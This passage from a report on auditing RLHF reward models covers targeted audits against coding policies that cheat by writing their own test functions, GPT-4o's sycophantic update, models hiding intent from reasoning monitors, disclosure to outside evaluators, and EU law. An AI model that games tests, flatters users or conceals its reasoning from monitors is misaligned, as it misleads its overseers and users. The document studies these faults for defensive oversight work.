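*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from targeting, though it studied program checks instead of preference reward models. In one of its two coding environments, a policy could pass a weak test by writing its own test function, while a full test suite revealed whether the solution worked. The policies already cheated in about a quarter of their responses when training began.

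The policy wrote 16 responses to each coding problem, and training compared the responses within each group of 16. If only one response in a group passes, it gets an upward push of 3.75, even if it passed by cheating, whereas if 12 pass, each gets a push of only 0.56. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passing responses first, until they had checked about a third of all passing responses.

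The size of the penalty for a caught cheat also mattered. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. If four responses in a group of 16 cheat and are scored as passes while the other 12 fail, the average is 1.25 and each cheat scores 2.25 above it. Lowering the cheats' scores to 0.5 makes all 16 scores equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Lowering them to −2.5 brings the average down to −0.25 and puts each cheat 2.25 below it, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

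With this penalty, targeted audits nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers audited groups in random order at the same rate, the policy still cheated in 36% to 52% of responses near the end of training, compared with 53% without audits. Targeting also required about half as many checks, because fewer passing responses were left to audit once cheating had declined. An audit rate of 20% was still enough, but 10% was not.

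In the second environment, random audits also suppressed cheating when the researchers increased the penalty to make up for the responses they didn't check. However, the share of new problems the policy solved was then 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. Like the results of Wang and colleagues, this suggests that large, infrequent corrections make training less effective.

The two studies don't imply a single best audit rate or a general rule about targeting. Wang and colleagues studied reward models that gave too much reward by varying amounts, while Li and colleagues studied clear-cut cheating that was already common. Both relied on a second judge that they treated as correct, and a developer working on open-ended writing or advice may not have one.

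Li and colleagues also forecast whether cheating would persist or nearly disappear. They used about 1,000 prompts to calculate whether training with the planned audits would initially push the starting policy towards cheating or away from it. This direction correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs. They had registered 16 of the forecasts beforehand, and 13 of those were right.

This is encouraging, but 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate from about 54% to 96%, even if the runs were independent. The researchers did not compare their method with a simpler forecast, and the strength of the push did not reliably predict which audit plan would work best. Their method also needs the policy's own responses, so it can be used to test a reward model before a full training run, but not without the policy.

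### Faults outside the reward model

A developer can also misuse an accurate reward model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

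Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.2, while the user-rating signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the user-rating signal has 20%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.34. If the weights change to 30% and 70%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.59. Neither signal has changed, so auditing each one separately would give the same results before and after the change in weights.

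Testing the finished policy did not prevent the release either. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. User approval had influenced both the training and the trial, which is the weakness Casper and colleagues identified in policy tests. In its earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later explanation was still an early assessment, so it remains uncertain how much each change contributed.

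A developer can also apply a reward or penalty to the wrong text. Suppose a developer wants a model to take fewer shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty by taking just as many shortcuts without mentioning them. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which training against a monitor of a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intent. An auditor who tested such a penalty on sample texts might find that it identified shortcuts correctly. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to check which text the penalty was applied to during training.

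Written reasoning can change even when no reward applies to it directly. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing experiment, the reward model scored only the finished stories, but the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. An auditor should therefore examine the complete reward calculation, including the weights and the text each part receives, and compare the policy's reasoning before and after training.

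### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The existing forecasts cover too few preference reward models and policies to show whether an audit can replace a training run. A better experiment would register forecasts in advance for many combinations of reward model and policy, such as the 80 pairs formed from ten reward models by different developers and eight starting policies. The reward model and policy should share a base model in some pairs but not in others, because Malik and colleagues found that sharing one can affect the result.

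One group of auditors would have access only to the reward models. Another would also see responses from the starting policies. Each group would list the habits it expected to become more common, give a probability for each, and predict how much the gold reward would rise and whether it would later fall. A simple baseline forecast could use the reward model's accuracy and assume that every policy will write longer responses with more formatting. Without this baseline, auditors could get credit for predicting habits that almost any training run produces.

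Other researchers would then train the policies with a fixed method, repeating the training several times. People who had not seen the forecasts would judge the responses and list the habits that had spread. The researchers could score each forecast by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the habit spread and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% would score 0.04 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, and lower scores are better. The researchers should also count harmful habits that no auditor had listed, since auditors can forecast familiar faults accurately and still miss the most important one.

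Distinguishing a method that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time takes about 80 independent forecasts from each method. Combinations that share a reward model or a policy are not fully independent, so 80 combinations would be a minimum. The experiment is manageable for small models. Wang and colleagues' runs each took about eight hours on four graphics processors, so three repeats of all 80 combinations would take roughly 7,700 processor-hours, plus the cost of human judges.

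If auditors who saw only the reward models did as well as those who also saw the policies' responses, developers could judge a reward model largely before training. If seeing the responses clearly helped, audits would need samples from the policy but perhaps not a full training run. If neither group beat the simple forecast, or if both missed most of the harmful habits, developers would have to rely on trial runs and on monitoring during training. The researchers could also use the forecasts to repair half of the reward models before training, to test whether a correct forecast leads to a better policy.

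## What developers should disclose about reward models, and to whom

That experiment would need reward models from ten developers, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots keep theirs private. Some researchers want these companies to publish details of their reward models. Others would accept the companies showing the details to outside auditors in confidence. The companies often reply that the details are trade secrets or could help someone misuse AI.

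### The arguments for openness and for secrecy

A company's choices about values enter the language model through the reward model, so Lambert and colleagues want companies to tell users which preferences the model is meant to follow. They also ask who labels the data and whether those people follow their instructions or their own values. They point out that researchers in other kinds of reinforcement learning usually publish learning curves, while papers on RLHF often give only a final accuracy. A curve can show reward hacking that a final accuracy doesn't show, such as the late fall in quality in Baldo and colleagues' counselling run.

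Publishing a reward model also lets outsiders test it. Anyone can download the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2, which is how outsiders discovered that it gave high scores to gibberish and triple spaces. But publishing can also spread faults. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A bias in that shared model or data could appear in most of them.

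Casper and colleagues want companies that use RLHF in high-stakes applications to be open with the public, auditors, or both. They accept that publishing details critical to a model's capabilities could help dangerous technology spread. However, they argue that a company can often describe its safety measures without revealing enough for anyone to copy the model, and that it can show auditors the rest in private.

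This argument works well for the fitting loss but less well for preference data. Developers use such similar fitting losses that a competitor would learn almost nothing from seeing one, whereas preference data is expensive to collect and directly useful to competitors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also favours confidential access. Anthropic counts "compute or training information" as commercially sensitive, and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. It therefore gives chosen evaluators deep access and lets them share their evidence and conclusions. Details of a reward model would presumably count as training information.

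The commercial case for secrecy is reasonable but limited. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model, so the recipe may be the more valuable part. A Reuters story syndicated by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

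Disclosure also carries some risk of misuse. Pathmanathan and Huang trained a policy to write bad responses by reversing the preference labels, and someone else could do the same with any published set of harmlessness pairs. Several such sets are already public, though, so one more may add little danger. A list of the reward model's faults is less useful to an attacker, unless the company also uses the reward model to filter live responses.

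None of these reasons justifies hiding how many annotators a company used, or whether anyone searched the reward model for faults.

### Reward Reports

A one-time disclosure goes out of date when the developer changes the reward. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that developers keep updating. It records what a system optimises for, the assumptions behind that choice, and each later change.

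An earlier paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), divides a machine-learning task into data, model and optimisation problem. Datasheets already described the data and model cards described the model, so Reward Reports would cover the optimisation problem. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new model card with every update would not be enough, because model cards don't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would prove them wrong.

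The last item could have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A Reward Report might have stated that the ratings should make replies more helpful, and that more agreement with users' false claims would count as failure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and writing down that failure criterion would have made the gap obvious.

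But Reward Reports depend on inside knowledge. Gilbert and colleagues wrote one for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta, although none of them worked there. Outsiders can organise what a company has published, but they can't record a change it never announced. The proposal also relies on developers to anticipate the right failure, which is the difficulty red-teaming is meant to overcome.

### What developers publish now

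The table compares two open developers, the Allen Institute and Skywork, with two closed ones, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Allen Institute's entries come mainly from the work of Malik and colleagues, and Skywork's from its 2025 paper. OpenAI's entries come from its accounts of sycophancy and goblins, and Anthropic's from its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the models and their safety tests.

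| Item | Allen Institute for AI | Skywork | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting loss | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry | Not given | Not given |
| Disagreement | One winner per pair; separate dataset with individual labels | Pairs tagged by how controversial they are, then filtered for consistency | Not given | Not given |
| Annotators | Mostly language models | People with a written protocol, and language models | Users' ratings, for one signal | Workers hired through data platforms |
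| Reward model evaluation | Benchmark, best-of-16 sampling and policy training | Seven benchmarks | Score comparisons after a fault appeared | Not given |
| Red-teaming | Not reported for the reward models | Benchmark of stylistic bias | Finished model only | Finished model only |

The separate dataset, MultiPref, has four labels for each pair. This makes the Allen Institute unusually open about annotator disagreement, though it trained its RewardBench 2 models mainly on other data.

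Skywork's paper is detailed, but an auditor would still have questions. In the first stage of data collection, people labelled pairs that the team used to check its reward model. Language models labelled the training pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The reward model therefore learned human preferences largely indirectly, from the language models' labels. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the team used its reward models to help decide which of the remaining public pairs to keep, with no further human labelling.

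Skywork's final training set contained 26 million of its 40 million preference pairs. Someone who has only the model's weights can't tell whether the 14 million pairs left out were mistakes or reflected unusual tastes. The paper lists the eight reward models as released, but describes the dataset only as collected and curated.

OpenAI's disclosures became somewhat more specific between 2025 and 2026. In its account of sycophancy, the company named the new signal but gave no figures for how that signal scored flattery. In its later account of the goblin problem, it reported how often the faulty signal favoured the creature words. OpenAI published both accounts only after users had noticed a problem.

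Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment, mostly to arguments about the finished models and the safeguards around them. It claims that the training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. An auditor checking that claim would want to know what the rewards favoured.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two closed companies, once published more about their reward models. Lambert and colleagues took the usual fitting loss from papers that researchers at the two companies wrote in 2021 and 2022. They also cited papers by both companies from 2019 to 2022 for how annotators compared or ranked responses.

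Even a published formula needs checking. Lambert and colleagues printed the loss as

L = log(1 + e^(chosen score − rejected score))

with the two scores the wrong way round. If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.3, this formula gives a loss of 1.46, when the correct value is 0.26. A developer who minimised the printed version would teach the reward model to prefer rejected responses. This is clearly a slip, but it shows why a developer should publish the code for the loss, or at least one worked value.

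### Which tests need which access

A company can allow many tests without handing over its reward model:

| Question for the audit | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Does the model rank known right answers first? | Scores |
| Does changing one irrelevant feature change the score? | Scores |
| Can a search find bad responses with high scores? | Scores, in large numbers |
| Do predicted chances match people's choices? | Scores and unfiltered held-out labels |
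| Which internal features accompany an unstable ranking? | Weights or activations |
| Is disagreement noise or a lasting difference? | Each annotator's labels, with anonymous codes and repeats |
| Did the choice of loss cause a fault? | Training pairs, starting network and training code |
| What is this policy likely to exploit? | Scores and the policy's own responses |

For the first three questions, the company could run a private service that accepts text and returns the reward model's score. It would have to return the score itself, because a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps. It would also have to allow enough requests for a search. REFORM, the search method of Pathmanathan and Huang, compares five possible tokens at each step, so it needs about 1,500 scores to write one 300-token response. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would make that search impractical while still allowing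 a small benchmark. The company could also study the auditor's requests and repair only the faults they reveal, so the auditor should hold back some test prompts.

With access to the weights, an auditor can run more thorough tests, and can do so on the company's own computers so that nothing leaves the company. But the weights don't contain the individual labels, so although anyone can download the Skywork model and search it for faults, they can't use it to check whether the annotators contradicted themselves.

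Individual labels are also the easiest material to lose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could study the most contested HelpSteer2 pairs only because they had the unpublished labels. A long record of one annotator's choices may reveal their politics or health. A developer can reduce this privacy risk by replacing names with codes and sharing labels on the most sensitive topics with auditors only in confidence.

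### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this documentation. Article 53 obliges companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep a technical file, and Annex XI lists its minimum contents. The file must describe the training methods, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also cover where the training data came from and how the company selected and filtered it.

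These words fit a reward model well. A language model trained by RLHF is optimised for the reward model's score, and treating annotator disagreement as noise is a design assumption. But the Annex doesn't mention reward models, fitting losses or annotator disagreement, so a company could write that it "optimised the model for human preferences" and argue that this was enough. To be sure of learning which loss the company used and how it treated disagreement, regulators would have to ask.

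Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, generally the largest, must also document their evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and changes made through alignment and fine-tuning. These duties too concern the language model, so a company could red-team its chatbot thoroughly without ever searching the reward model for flaws.

The company must give the technical file on request to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities, which have to protect trade secrets. Businesses that build on the model receive a shorter set of documents, and the public gets only a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the technical file unless the model poses systemic risk. A reward model that only returns scores would probably not count as a general-purpose model, so the duty falls on whoever provides the language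 model trained with it.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law therefore already requires large closed developers to make confidential disclosures to regulators, but its terms are too general to guarantee a useful audit of the reward model.

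### How private evidence changed an outside judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. It did not audit a reward model. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which contained material missing from the public version.

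The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples withheld from the public, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have reached the same conclusion about risk while trusting the monitoring too much.

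Baldo and colleagues' counselling reward model had almost the same accuracy before and after its repair. A reader who saw only those two figures would not learn that policies trained with either version had developed bad habits. An auditor who also saw the lists of habits might still approve the chatbot, but would insist on closer monitoring during the next training run.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments didn't change their conclusions. METR had much wider access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but this time they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

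According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

This complicates the argument of Casper and colleagues, because private disclosure can give an auditor the facts but everyone else then has to trust the auditor. METR's assessment was probably redacted unusually heavily because it covered how fast a company does AI research, which its rivals want to know. Much of the evidence about a reward model, such as a finding that it gives long answers a bonus, should be easier to publish.

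Trust also depends on who chooses the auditor. NDTV reports that six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge redactions. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need approval to publish.

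Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that such arrangements are voluntary. It also describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody embedded in an AI company should have other significant business with it. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with the company.

### Who should see what

Developers should publish the exact fitting loss, the rule for ties and disagreement, and how they recruited and instructed annotators. They should also publish agreement rates by topic, the results of reward model tests, and the budget and success rate of any red-team search. Readers need this information to judge whether the developer looked for obvious faults, and it would not let a competitor rebuild the reward model. Developers could sensibly record later changes to the reward signals and their weights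 in a Reward Report.

Auditors need the scores, the individual labels and the full list of faults found, along with the weights when a test requires them. They should also see both the public and private versions of the developer's report, so they can judge whether the omissions from the public version are misleading. Anthropic gave METR both versions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

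A developer may have good reason to delay publishing a particular exploit until it has repaired the reward model. But the developer should still disclose immediately that the fault exists and which released models were trained on the faulty scores, because people are already using those models.
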